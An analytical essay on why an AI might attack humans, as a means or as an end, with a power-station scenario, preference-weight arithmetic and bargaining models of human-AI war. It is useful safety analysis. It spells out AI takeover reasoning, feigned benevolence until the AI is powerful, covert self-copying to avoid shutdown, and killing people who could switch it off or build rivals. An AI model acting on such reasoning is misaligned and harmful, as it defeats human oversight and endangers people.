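# Instrumental and Terminal Hostility of AI Toward Humans

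## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) could attack people for two different kinds of reason. It may attack as a means to another goal, because the people threaten it, compete with it or could shut it down. Or it may value the harm for its own sake. Both differ from harm that an AI causes as a side effect of pursuing another goal, which is the danger that AI safety researchers have most often described.

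Take a power station with forty people on shift, and an AI that controls enough machinery to kill them.

Suppose the AI demolishes the station with the staff inside because it needs the land for a computing centre. Its plan doesn't take the staff into account, and it would have demolished the station even if they had all been at home that day. This is *side-effect harm*, meaning harm an AI causes while pursuing something else, without aiming at humans. The attitude behind it is *indifference*, which means giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans.

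Now suppose the AI runs on electricity from the station, and it kills the staff so that they can't cut its power. This time the deaths are part of the plan, but only because of what the staff are able to do. If the AI had a second power supply that nobody could reach, it would lose its reason for killing them. *Instrumental hostility* is deliberate aggression against humans that an AI adopts because it serves some other goal.

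Or suppose the AI has no use for the land, and the staff cannot interfere with it. It kills them because it prefers a world in which they are dead. It would give up machinery and electricity to kill them, and it would have a reason to follow them if they moved to another town. This is *terminal hostility*, aggression that comes from valuing human harm, frustration or death for its own sake.

Forty people die in every version, and an investigator at the gate might find the same wreckage. The versions differ in what the AI would have done if the situation had been slightly different, which the investigator couldn't determine from the damage alone.

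An AI that is indifferent to humans can still attack particular people. The AI that killed the staff to protect its electricity may have given their lives no weight, and attacked them because they could reach a switch. Indifference rules out only an attack made for the sake of the harm.

### Goals, misalignment and takeover

A *terminal goal* is something an agent values for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. Most people who want money want it instrumentally, for what it buys.

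The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), imagines an AI whose only terminal goal (Bostrom's term is "final goal") is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Nobody has told this AI to value its own survival, but it still has a reason to keep operating, because doing so lets it count more grains. Self-preservation is an instrumental goal here, and Bostrom expects it to arise under a fairly wide range of conditions, whatever the terminal goal.

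Bostrom's paper also defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any terminal goal. On this view, an AI does not become kind just by becoming more intelligent. The thesis allows for a brilliant AI that cares only about sand, as well as one that cares about making people suffer. Bostrom offers it as a claim about which combinations are possible. It does not address which are likely, since that depends on how people build AI systems.

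An AI is *misaligned* when the goals it pursues differ from the ones its developers meant it to have. The power-station AI is misaligned in every version of the story, assuming nobody asked for the forty deaths, so an AI can be misaligned without being hostile.

*Takeover* means misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power from humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes takeover in terms from international relations. A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy. If the superintelligence escapes human control, it might take that position instead.

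An AI can kill people without taking over, as the AI at the power station does when it kills forty people. Another AI might take all power and leave people alive, even prosperous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls that outcome permanent disempowerment if humanity has no realistic way to regain power, and distinguishes it from extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

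### Where the question comes from

Fiction supplied a model for each kind of hostility. In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military supercomputer named AM becomes sentient and kills nearly all of humanity out of hatred for the makers who limited it. It keeps five survivors alive underground to torture them, and gains nothing else from doing so. Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films, has a more practical motive. It starts a nuclear war because its operators try to switch it off. In the second film, it fires on Russia because it expects the Russian counterstrike to hit its enemies in the United States.

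Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," adding that people are made of atoms the AI can use for something else. The sentence also appears in the draft, Yudkowsky (2006). The surrounding passage describes an AI with molecular nanotechnology that can rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Such an AI does not need robot armies or blackmail, because people are no obstacle to it. People may be an obstacle to a less powerful AI, which would then have a motive to act against them that the famous sentence leaves out.

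Indifference nevertheless became the standard picture. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) has a section headed "Indifference, Not Malice". It attributes to science fiction the idea that AIs would spontaneously come to resent their low status, as a primate might. The danger it considers more plausible is that human survival takes scarce resources that AIs may use for other things. Yet a few lines later it describes an AI with Skynet's motive, avoiding destruction, but without the emotion. An unsafe AI might feign benevolence until it was powerful, since being destroyed would keep it from its goals.

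By 2016 this view was close to standard. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of the debate, concluded that the risks of AI arise from indifference, not malevolence. That same year, Yudkowsky argued to the economist Bryan Caplan that a machine that maximises paperclips doesn't hate anyone, but would make fewer paperclips if it left a person alive. Caplan (2016) agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

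However, the standard picture had always included deliberate harm as well as side effects. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that even an entirely indifferent AI would destroy humanity. Some of the harm he describes is purely a side effect, as when the AI wraps the sun in energy collectors and the Earth freezes. But he also argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them is easier than guarding against the rival. An AI that acted on this reasoning would be both indifferent and instrumentally hostile in the terms above, because it would attack humans deliberately as a means to an end while giving their welfare no weight.

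Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the emphasis in a reply to Soares. He thought it possible that an AI with no concern for people at all would kill them incidentally for resources, but less likely than several alternatives, such as war between AI systems or killing by relatively weak AIs during a takeover. He also mentioned AIs whose preferences happen not to fit with human survival, including AIs that "may just not like humans very much". Christiano made this remark in passing and didn't explain how an AI would come to dislike humans, so it is weak evidence of terminal hostility, though it does show that a prominent researcher declined to rule it out.

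Work on cruelty came mostly from people who study *s-risks*, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites writing on them from 2016 onwards. An AI's motive may be a detail to someone who mainly worries about extinction, but it can matter more than the death toll to someone who mainly worries about suffering. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) separates "incidental" suffering, which is a side effect of an efficient way to reach some goal, from "agential" suffering, which arises because an agent actively wants to cause harm. (A third category covers suffering in nature.) Baumann's example of incidental suffering is factory farming, where the farmer wants cheap meat and the misery is a side effect. Baumann lists sadism, hatred and retribution as agential causes.

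Baumann's distinction differs slightly from the one between instrumental and terminal hostility. The agential category also includes threats that one side in a war makes to force the other to yield, and an agent may make such a threat, or even carry it out, without valuing the suffering in itself. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, does separate instrumental from terminal hostility. Under its definition of *spite*, an agent values thwarting what others want for its own sake, whether always or only in certain circumstances. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from punishment that an agent hands out for instrumental reasons.

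They also asked how an AI might become spiteful. One of their answers was that an AI that learns by imitating people could pick up spite from those who retaliate even when it does them no good. In 2012 Bostrom had judged it easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values and dispositions. The indifference picture depends heavily on that judgement, because resentment and revenge are human traits, and an AI written from scratch has no particular reason to share them. But large language models first learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote. That text is full of grudges, massacres and torture, and it includes stories about hostile AIs such as AM and Skynet. Whether a model learns motives from this material, or only a manner of speaking, is an empirical question.

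### Why the kind matters

Instrumental hostility ends when it stops being useful. Once the power-station AI has its own power supply, or the staff have lost access to the switch, further killing gains it nothing and may work against its goals. The AI and the staff might even reach an agreement. Terminal hostility has no such stopping point. An AI that wants deaths would naturally stop only when it ran out of people to kill. An AI that wants suffering lacks even that limit, because it has a reason to keep its victims alive, as AM does with its five captives for more than a century. A terminal preference can still be limited, however. It may be weak enough for other goals to outweigh it, or it may concern only people who the AI believes have wronged it.

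The choice of victims also differs. An instrumentally hostile AI targets people who could threaten it, such as operators who can shut it down, soldiers, and engineers who could build a rival. It has no reason to target a remote village that poses no threat, although the villagers may still die from side effects of its actions. A terminally hostile AI's targets depend on what it wants. Macé and colleagues distinguish a general wish to frustrate others from vengefulness and from spite toward a particular group, and each would endanger different people.

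Mistaking one kind of hostility for another would do the most harm when people try to prevent an attack. If an AI attacks because people threaten it, then lowering the threat, or making peace worth more to it than fighting, could remove the motive. The same concessions to a terminally hostile AI would leave the motive intact and might give it better means to attack. Deterrence would also be weaker, because, as Macé and colleagues point out, a spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as a gain and so minds a mutually destructive fight less than an ordinary agent would. Their proposals therefore concern training, before any conflict starts. They expect agents to protect the preferences they already have, which makes a spiteful preference hard to remove later. Neither peace terms nor a training process free of spite does much for people who are simply in the way of something an AI is about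 to build. They need the AI to give their survival some positive weight, or barriers that keep it off the site.

### Preferences, not feelings

An AI could be hostile without being conscious. When we say that it "wants" the staff dead, we mean that it ranks outcomes in which they die above outcomes in which they live and acts on that ranking, which it could do without feeling anything. Bostrom makes a similar point about instrumental goals when he notes that people file a tax return every year for good instrumental reasons, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

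Everyday words for terminal hostility (hatred, cruelty, malice) name feelings, but even in humans the preference can be separated from the feeling. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler (2025) classifies a person as sadistic if they deeply want someone to suffer because the other person deserves it, even if they take no pleasure in the suffering. The definition depends on a direct preference for more suffering. *Sadism* in an AI likewise means a terminal preference for others' suffering, as distinct from their death or defeat.

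Sienicki and Sienicki go further and call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question. They argue, correctly, that a system may resist human intervention without hating anyone, and that dangerous behaviour does not imply malevolence. They also think the question offers little guidance about which mechanisms to investigate, but that is true only if "hate" means an emotion. If the question is about terminal preferences, its answer has consequences that an engineer or a negotiator could act on, including whether there is anything to negotiate about.

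Under the same reading, a chatbot can print threats without being hostile, just as a novelist can write them. The chatbot is hostile in the sense used here only if harm to people, as a means or an end, plays a part in how it selects its actions.

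## How to tell harm as a means from harm as an end

An AI that attacks people ranks the outcome in which it has harmed them above the outcome in which it has left them alone. The reason for that ranking is easier to find if we split it into two parts:

V = G + w × H

V is the value the AI places on an outcome. G measures how well the outcome serves the AI's other goals, H measures how well people fare, and w is the weight the AI gives to H. If w is positive, the AI cares about people to some degree. If w is zero, the AI is indifferent to them. If w is negative, the AI is terminally hostile, because it counts people's losses as gains.

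The sign of the weight doesn't determine whether the AI will attack. At the power station, forty staff can cut off the AI's electricity. Suppose securing the supply is worth 10 units to its other goals, each death lowers H by 1, and killing the staff has no drawback for those goals. Locking the staff out of the control room would secure the supply just as well, but the steel doors would use resources worth 1 unit. The table gives the value of each choice compared with leaving the staff alone. In the last column, the AI has a second supply that nobody can reach, so killing the staff would not help its other goals.

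| Weight | Lock the staff out | Kill the staff | Kill the staff when they are no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 6 | −4 |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |

At a weight of zero, the AI kills forty people to save the price of the doors, which is instrumental hostility without ill will. At 0.1 it buys the doors, but if there were none to buy, it would kill everyone, because it values the electricity at 10 and the forty lives at 4 in total. An AI can therefore care a little about every person at the station and still kill them all. A weight above 0.025 is enough to save them if the AI can buy the doors, but the weight must be above 0.25 if it can't. So a little care protects people when the AI can avoid harming them by giving up little, and may not protect them otherwise.

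The last column distinguishes indifference from terminal hostility. At zero, the AI has no reason to kill people who can't threaten it, and the smallest inconvenience would deter it. At −0.1, it kills them anyway and would give up to 4 units to do so.

Someone who puts a negative weight on another person's welfare will accept some harm to themselves in order to hurt that person, and people differ in how much they say they would accept. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark personality traits, reports survey answers from more than 37,000 people. About 21% agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two. If they mean it, and the punches hurt equally, they put a weight of −0.5 or lower on that person's welfare. Respondents risked nothing by agreeing, so the true figure may be quite different. The essay defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's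 well-being or to fail to value it, so the term covers both negative and zero weights. Combining them may be sensible when deciding who should hold power, but the two weights predict different behaviour once the victims are harmless.

This can work even if the AI has no number stored inside it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes describing AI systems in terms of beliefs and goals to the extent that doing so is useful. The description works best for a system that pursues coherent goals across many situations. Ward notes that irrelevant features of a prompt may change a language model's behaviour. A weight inferred from one such episode may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

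### Three forms of spite

A single weight for all of humanity is too coarse, since an agent can wish one person well and another ill. The definition of spite that Macé and colleagues use allows for this, because it includes agents that want to frustrate others only under some conditions. Each of their three forms of spite amounts to a different pattern of weights:

- *Generalised spite* puts a negative weight on other agents in general.
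- *Retributive spite*, or vengefulness, puts a negative weight only on those who the agent believes have wronged it or broken a norm.
- *Group-specific spite* puts a negative weight on anyone the agent associates with a particular group.

They write that an unconditional wish to seriously harm others is rare in humans, while a wish to punish wrongdoing is found everywhere. Spite towards outgroups falls somewhere in between, and seems to have played a large part in genocides and war crimes.

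Conditional forms of hostility are harder to detect. A retributively spiteful AI could care about the welfare of nearly everyone and treat strangers well for years. An evaluator who only watched it deal with strangers would find nothing wrong, because nobody had yet done anything it considered an offence.

Spite also differs from sadism in what H measures. For a spiteful agent, H measures how far people get what they want, whether or not they ever find out. Such an agent would have a reason to burn a dead novelist's last manuscript, because this frustrates the novelist's wishes even though it causes them no pain. A sadistic agent would have a reason to burn it only if doing so upset someone living.

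### Five tests on one case

Suppose the staff at the power station tried to cut the AI's electricity, and the AI killed twenty-eight of them. Twelve escaped to a town eighty kilometres away. The AI has since built a second supply that none of them can reach. Over the next month, three of the twelve die in their sleep from gas leaks, and an investigator traces the leaks to valves the AI opened remotely.

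The investigator first asks whether the aggression stopped once the staff could no longer obstruct the AI. It didn't, which is some evidence of terminal hostility. However, an instrumentally hostile AI responds to the threats it believes exist, and this one may expect the survivors to come back with explosives. If the killing had stopped, that would also have been weak evidence of instrumental hostility, since a terminally hostile AI might be waiting for a safer moment.

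One test is to compare what the AI gives up to keep killing people with the damage it expects to prevent. Opening a gas valve takes almost no resources, so it reveals little about the motive. But suppose the AI gave up 3 units' worth of computing to break into a town's gas network and kill the remaining survivors. If the survivors had a 1% chance of doing 100 units of damage to the AI, killing them was worth 1 unit as a precaution, and the other 2 units need another explanation. To apply this test, the investigator has to estimate how much the AI thinks it could lose. An AI that expects to run for centuries may value its own survival so highly that it would use a lot of computing to remove even a tiny risk.

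Psychologists have run a human version of these two tests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* describes an experiment in which Erin Buckels and colleagues let people blast an opponent with white noise. Of the participants who scored high on a dark personality trait, only the sadists turned the noise up on an innocent opponent once they realised that the opponent wouldn't fight back. They were also the only ones willing to spend extra time and energy for the chance to blast an innocent opponent.

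The next step is to offer the AI confinement or exile in place of death. Negotiators propose to move the nine survivors to an island with no radio, guard them at human expense, and let the AI watch through its own cameras. For an instrumentally hostile AI, this should be about as good as killing them, and it saves the effort of hunting them down. Even an indifferent AI might refuse if it had to pay for the guards or didn't trust them, so the offer has to demand little of the AI and be easy to verify. If the AI still refuses, that is stronger evidence of terminal hostility than the gas leaks. Acceptance would not rule out terminal hostility, because exile also frustrates people, and a sadistic AI might like to have its victims in one place.

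The AI's choice of targets is also evidence. Ten of the twelve who escaped had joined in the attempt to cut the power, and the other two had been in the canteen. All three of the dead were among the ten. The AI might still have chosen them because they were dangerous, since people who have tried once may try again. But one of the dead had gone blind since the escape and could not have found the switch. The AI has also ignored a contractor in the same town who designed its control system and could disable it faster than any of them. Perhaps it expects the contractor not to try. Danger does not explain the blind man's death as easily, which suggests that the AI selects people for what they did. If it had also killed the two who had been in the canteen, and then their retired colleagues, group-specific spite would have been a better explanation.

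The last question is whether the AI wants its victims dead or wants them to suffer. The gas killed people before they woke, so this AI seems to want them dead. The answer shows what H stands for. Suppose H measures how a person feels, with 1 for a comfortable life, 0 for death and −1 for torment. An AI that gives H a weight of −1 would rank torment highest, then death, then comfort, so it would keep its victims alive to torment them. An AI that wants people dead must be counting something else, such as whether they exist. The method alone can mislead, since an interrogator may cause pain to get information, and a sadist with little time may kill quickly.

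Aristotle makes this distinction between anger and hatred in the *Rhetoric*. The angry man wants the offender to suffer and to feel it, while the hater wants his target to cease to exist and does not mind whether the target feels anything. Aristotle defines anger as an impulse to take revenge for a slight and says it is always directed at a particular person. Hatred can be directed at a whole class, such as thieves or informers, and needs no personal offence. Aristotle says that anger ends when its target dies, because the dead can no longer feel what the angry man wants them to feel.

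The AI at the power station fits neither description, because it has the grievance that goes with anger but the aim that goes with hatred. In people, a grievance may usually come with a wish for the victim to feel the harm, but the formula doesn't require the two to occur together, so an investigator who has established one should not assume the other. Nor should anyone count on the AI calming down. Aristotle thought that time cures anger, though not hatred, but a weight in an AI's preferences need not fade.

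Aristotle was writing for public speakers, and added that when people dispute whether an act came from anger or hatred, a speaker can attribute it to whichever he prefers. A single act often fits either explanation. The tests reduce this ambiguity by adding information about what the AI does when circumstances change.

### Revenge, habit and policy

An AI's vengefulness can be terminal even if the AI acquired it because vengefulness deters. People hesitate to attack an agent that is known to take revenge, and Macé and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an AI became vengeful for this reason. They draw on a branch of game theory in which each agent pursues its own preferences, and selection then favours the preferences that lead to the best results for the agents that have them. Deterrence can explain why a vengeful preference spread even if the agent itself never thinks about deterrence,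 and such an agent will take revenge even when there is nobody left to deter.

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) found that people will spend money to punish someone who will never learn of the punishment. In the study, 111 men played a series of trust games for money, each with different partners. The player and a bystander could entrust money to a third person, the trustee, who could send back half of what he received, a quarter or nothing. The player could then spend up to 5 Swiss francs on punishment, and every 0.10 francs he spent took 0.20 from the trustee. The trustee would learn about the punishment in only some rounds, and the player knew which ones.

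Someone who punishes only to deter has no reason to punish in secret. Someone who is spiteful in general, or who just dislikes unequal payoffs, should punish equally when a computer has decided how much the trustee sends back. Even in secret, the players punished trustees who kept everything more than they punished fair ones, and they did so more when the trustee had made the choice himself, which fits retribution. They also spent more when the trustee would find out, which fits a wish to deter as well, although Crockett and colleagues point out that some players may have wanted the trustee to feel bad. The players paid one unit to take away two, the same price as in the survey question about punches, but with real money.

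The players' own accounts were a poor guide to their motives. On a five-point scale, they rated retribution as a motive at 1.75 on average and deterrence at 3.06, but the retribution ratings had essentially no correlation with how much retributive punishment a player handed out. An investigator shouldn't rely on an AI's explanation of its motives either, especially when one answer would make the AI look safer.

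The origin of a motive does not settle whether it is instrumental or terminal now. A preference that arose because it deterred attackers may have become terminal. Conversely, an AI that learned to make threats by imitating cruel people might now use them only as a bargaining tactic. Origins can still help predict when a motive will show itself, since a disposition that arose through deterrence will probably respond to offences and leave bystanders alone.

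Instrumental goals can also turn into terminal ones. A miser may start out wanting money for what it buys and end up wanting it for its own sake. Similarly, an AI that has often attacked people because they were in its way might come to attack people who aren't. But it would look the same from outside if the AI wrongly believed these people were still a threat, or if it were acting out of habit. Anderson and Huesmann (2003), in *Human Aggression*, note that people who often use aggression to get what they want can come to do it automatically. If the cause is an outdated belief, good evidence that the people are no longer a threat should stop the attacks. To check for a habit, the investigator could block the AI's usual method. If the AI has been using the town's gas supply to attack people, and it turns to the water supply when the gas is shut off, it is pursuing a goal. Even a clear result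 may not last, because, as Ward argues, an AI that can reflect on its goals may also change them.

Punishment meant to deter is the hardest case because it can look like revenge in almost every detail. Suppose the AI had announced that it would kill anyone who tried to cut its power. It might then hunt down the people who tried, at a loss to itself and long after they had become harmless, so that the next group would believe the threat. It would fail the first two tests. It might also reject exile as too mild, choose its targets by what they had done, and make them suffer if that would frighten others more.

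The facts an AI responds to can reveal whether it harms people as a means or as an end. According to *Punishment*, an article on the uses of punishment, someone who punishes to stop an offender from reoffending should concentrate on intentional harm, on offenders whose behaviour can change, and on those likely to reoffend. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* contrasts a retributive judge, who looks at the damage and the criminal's intention, with a judge who cares about consequences and looks at how widely the public knows of the crime and how likely such crimes are to be discovered. Similarly, if an AI harms people more severely when more people are watching, that suggests the harm is a means, whereas severity that rises with the size of the offence suggests it is an end.

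One could also offer to fake the offenders' deaths. If everyone else would believe the fake, an AI that punishes as policy could accept the offer and let the offenders live in hiding, but a vengeful AI would gain nothing from it. Crockett and colleagues tested the opposite case, real punishment that nobody could see.

The AI at the power station disguised its killings as accidents. A policy of retaliating to deter others could explain them only if other people could inspect the AI and learn that it takes revenge in secret. If nobody can, retributive spite is the best explanation. Real cases will seldom be this clear. Macé and colleagues want AIs to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and in 2023 they listed finding good tests to distinguish such punishment from spite as an open problem.

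### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists long sorted human aggression in a similar way, and some now think this was a mistake. *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) summarises the traditional view. Hostile aggression was impulsive, angry and provoked, and its ultimate aim was to harm the victim. Instrumental aggression was premeditated and unprovoked, and served some other aim. Bushman and Anderson (2001) called on psychologists to "pull the plug" on this dichotomy for humans, arguing that it confuses what a person wants with how much the person thinks before acting, and that it doesn't account for acts with several motives. For example, someone who spends ten years planning the ruin of a former business partner acts with premeditation, as in instrumental aggression, but wants the harm for its own sake, as in hostile aggression.

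The question of aims remains despite their criticism. Anderson and Bushman treat the intention to harm as part of all aggression, since even a robber means to hurt or frighten the victim. They then distinguish acts by their ultimate goal, which is mainly profit in robbery and mainly harm in assault. Anderson and Huesmann replace the two categories with four scales. One measures how far the ultimate goal is to harm the victim rather than benefit the aggressor, which is close to what the weight in the formula measures. The others measure the amount of hostile emotion, how automatic the act is, and how far the aggressor considered the consequences.

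The old categories remain in use, often under the names "reactive" and "proactive". *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* (2024) calls this split the best known but notes that there is no consensus on how to classify aggression. Better measurement has answered part of the criticism. *Do Distinct Groups of Reactively and Proactively Aggressive Children Exist?* (2021) explains that older questionnaires asked about the same act under both headings, so a child who often hit others scored high on both. Newer questionnaires ask about motives separately from how often the child is aggressive, and the reactive and proactive scores are then only weakly correlated.

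Still, the psychologists' labels don't transfer well to AI. The 2021 study gives "hits for fun" as an example of a proactive motive from the older questionnaires. It is proactive because nobody provoked the child, but a child who hits for fun may be closer to a sadist than to a robber. For an AI, it is safer to define the categories by what the harm is for, and to leave out provocation, speed and emotion. A system may plan an act of pure spite over months, or fire on an intruder within a millisecond under a rule whose only purpose is to protect its power supply. Whether harm is a means or an end can also be a matter of degree.

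The formula also handles mixed motives, which the old dichotomy could not. Suppose that killing the staff would bring the AI a gain of 3 from added security and a loss of 5, and that its hostility adds 4 to the gain. Neither motive would be enough alone, but together they outweigh the loss. Removing either one would therefore have prevented the attack, and there is no use in asking which was the real one. If the security had been worth 10, the AI would have attacked even without the hostility. The hostility would then have made no difference to those forty deaths, and might only be discovered later, when the AI also killed somebody who posed no threat to it.

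## How to check whether attacking humans would serve an AI's goals

In the power-station example, a secure electricity supply was assumed to be worth 10 units to the AI's other goals. For a real scenario, someone has to estimate that figure and then check whether attacking people is the AI's best way to get what it wants. Accounts of AI catastrophe usually rely on one of three reasons for an attack: people could switch the AI off, they compete with it for resources, or they could build a rival AI. An AI may have all of these reasons or none, depending on its goals and situation.

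### People could switch the AI off

Like Bostrom's sand-counting AI, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky argues that an AI would probably also benefit from making sure nobody heavily modifies it.

This reason is weak if the AI has little left to lose. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or starting a war would delay the milk. Once the AI has delivered it, the AI loses nothing if its owner switches it off. Similarly, modification threatens an AI only if it has a reason to keep its present goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Helena Ward and Semler, disputes the common view that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals.

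An attack also has to reduce the AI's risk of being shut down. Suppose people have a 2% chance of switching the AI off if it does nothing, and a 10% chance of defeating an attack and then switching it off. Attacking would make shutdown five times as likely. An attack helps only if it is less likely to fail than the AI is to be switched off without one. Even then, the AI may have a safer option, such as copying itself to computers its operators don't know about. Karnofsky concedes that defeating all of humanity might seem a disproportionate way to avoid deactivation, but he expects it from an AI that is able to do it and has no ethical constraints. He adds that "defeating" people could mean containing them rather than killing them.

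*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's power to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, but concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". For example, a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown is a disadvantage, but few goals would justify a war to remove it.

An AI's incentive to attack people depends partly on what it expects them to do. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. The game can have two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both sides stay peaceful, and in the other, both attack. Once the AI's incentive to fight passes a threshold, only the violent equilibrium remains. An AI that expects an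 imminent attack has more reason to fight, so a visible plan to shut it down could provoke the violence the plan was meant to prevent.

An AI no longer has a reason to attack humans to prevent its shutdown when they can't switch it off anymore, when it has good evidence that they don't intend to, or when it has finished what it set out to do.

### People use resources the AI wants

Resources give an AI a reason to attack only if it wants more than it has, people hold or use some of what it wants, and taking it would be better for the AI than buying it or looking elsewhere. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI could take both the sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect.

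The deaths that followed could still be purely a side effect. Competition for resources leads to hostility when people would defend what they have, or when the AI wants to stop them from using it up.

In his reply to Soares, Christiano estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI roughly a billionth or a trillionth more resources. He thought speed could matter much more if several AIs were fighting each other. Developing a few days faster would add almost nothing to the AIs' combined resources, but it could let one AI take a much larger share than its rivals, and people might be in the way. Soares doubted that such fights would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead. If Christiano is right, this motive endangers people most while the AIs are still fighting for the lead.

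People may also be worth more to an AI as trading partners. Soares thinks this protection would be temporary, and compares people to farm animals. We keep cows partly because we can't yet reassemble their parts into something more useful to us, whereas the number of horses fell sharply after cars were invented. An AI that could turn people's atoms into better trading partners would have no commercial reason to keep the people. An AI therefore loses its reason to attack people for resources when it has enough for its goals or can get more from them by trading than by attacking, but that reason may return if people no longer have anything the AI needs.

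### People could build a rival AI

An AI that has plenty of resources and that nobody can switch off might still have a reason to attack people who could build another AI as capable as itself. That reason would remain even if the builders wished the existing AI well and were only trying to make a better product.

An AI has this reason to kill people, to stop them from building a rival, only if they have the chips, electricity and expertise to build one and the rival's goals would clash with the AI's own. Killing everyone who might attempt the project must also be easier than stopping it by milder means. Soares defends this last condition by pointing out that people would try to subvert any system that monitored them. One reader replied in the comments that running several superintelligent AI police for every human would take little energy compared with keeping that human alive. Christiano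 also thought the threat negligible for a very powerful AI, but allowed that a weaker one might find it hard to make sure people were no threat without killing them.

This suggests the motive is strongest in an AI that can defeat humanity but can't yet police it. The motive disappears once the AI controls the chip factories and large data centres, or can reliably detect anyone who tries to build a rival.

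### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

Even if people threaten an AI's goals, fighting them is wasteful. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) uses this fact to analyse conflict between humanity and AIs that have roughly human-level power and whose goals conflict with humanity's. It starts from the political scientist James Fearon's *bargaining model* of war, in which two sides dispute a pot of resources. They can agree to divide it, or they can fight, and the winner takes whatever the war hasn't destroyed.

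Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources to each side, so each side prefers any share above 0.4 to fighting. Humans get more than 0.4 if the AI gets less than 0.6. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. These splits make up the *bargaining range*.

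The range moves with the balance of power. If the AI had only a 30% chance of winning, war would be worth 0.24 to the AI and 0.56 to humans, and the range would run from 0.24 to 0.44. Its width is always the share that war would destroy, which is 0.2 in both cases. As long as war destroys something and both sides agree on the odds, there is a deal that both prefer to war.

Both sides may prefer some peaceful division to war even if the current division isn't one of them. If people own nearly everything and the AI has 0.1 of the pot, an AI with an even chance of winning would rather fight than accept the status quo. (This is one argument for giving AIs property rights.) But the AI would rather have 0.45 than fight, so conflicting goals alone don't explain a war. Something must also keep the two sides from reaching a deal or trusting it.

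### When the two sides disagree about who would win

The bargaining range can disappear if both sides are too optimistic. Suppose fighting would destroy a fifth of the pot, and the AI and humans each believe they have a 65% chance of winning. Each expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the original pot from war, and no division can give both of them that much. With these losses, a deal becomes impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

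Goldstein expects disagreements of this kind to be unusually common between AIs and humans. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory. The two sides have never fought before, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. AIs and humans may also reason differently from the same evidence. Goldstein especially worries about people who can imagine AI only as a docile tool, and who therefore put their own chance of victory at 100%. They would demand 0.8 of the pot, which an AI would accept only if it put its own chance at 25% or less.

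The two sides can't necessarily solve this by telling each other how strong they are. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) explains that a strong side needs a large share to keep it from fighting, so a weak side has a reason to pretend to be strong. To discourage bluffing, a large demand has to carry some risk of war, so no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have private information about their military strength. Private information about how much each side minds fighting is less dangerous, because in the paper's model a division in proportion to military strength would still satisfy everyone.

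Bargaining can also fail when neither side has private information. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, that can make binding promises about how they will bargain. If Alice locks in a demand for 50% of a resource while Bob locks in a demand for 70%, they may fight even though each would have preferred a compromise. Credible commitments help an agent keep its word, but they also let it commit too early to a demand that the other side can't meet.

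### When one side is growing stronger

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish two kinds of attack that arise from fear. A *preemptive* attack is meant to forestall an enemy who is about to strike, while a *preventive* attack is meant to stop an enemy from becoming stronger later. Goldstein's main example of a preventive motive is Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens, which Thucydides blamed for the Peloponnesian War. A more recent example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

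A numerical example shows why a deal can fail. Suppose humans and an AI divide a pot worth 1 every year for eleven years. A war would destroy a fifth of each year's pot, and the winner would keep the rest. Each side has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but from next year the AI's chance will be 90%. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.4 a year, or 4.4 in total. If they make peace, the most they can get is the whole pot this year and 0.28 in each of the following ten, because war will then be worth 0.72 a year to the AI. That totals 3.8, which is less than they can expect from fighting now. The AI would benefit from promising them more, but the promise wouldn't be credible, because a year later the AI could do better by breaking it.

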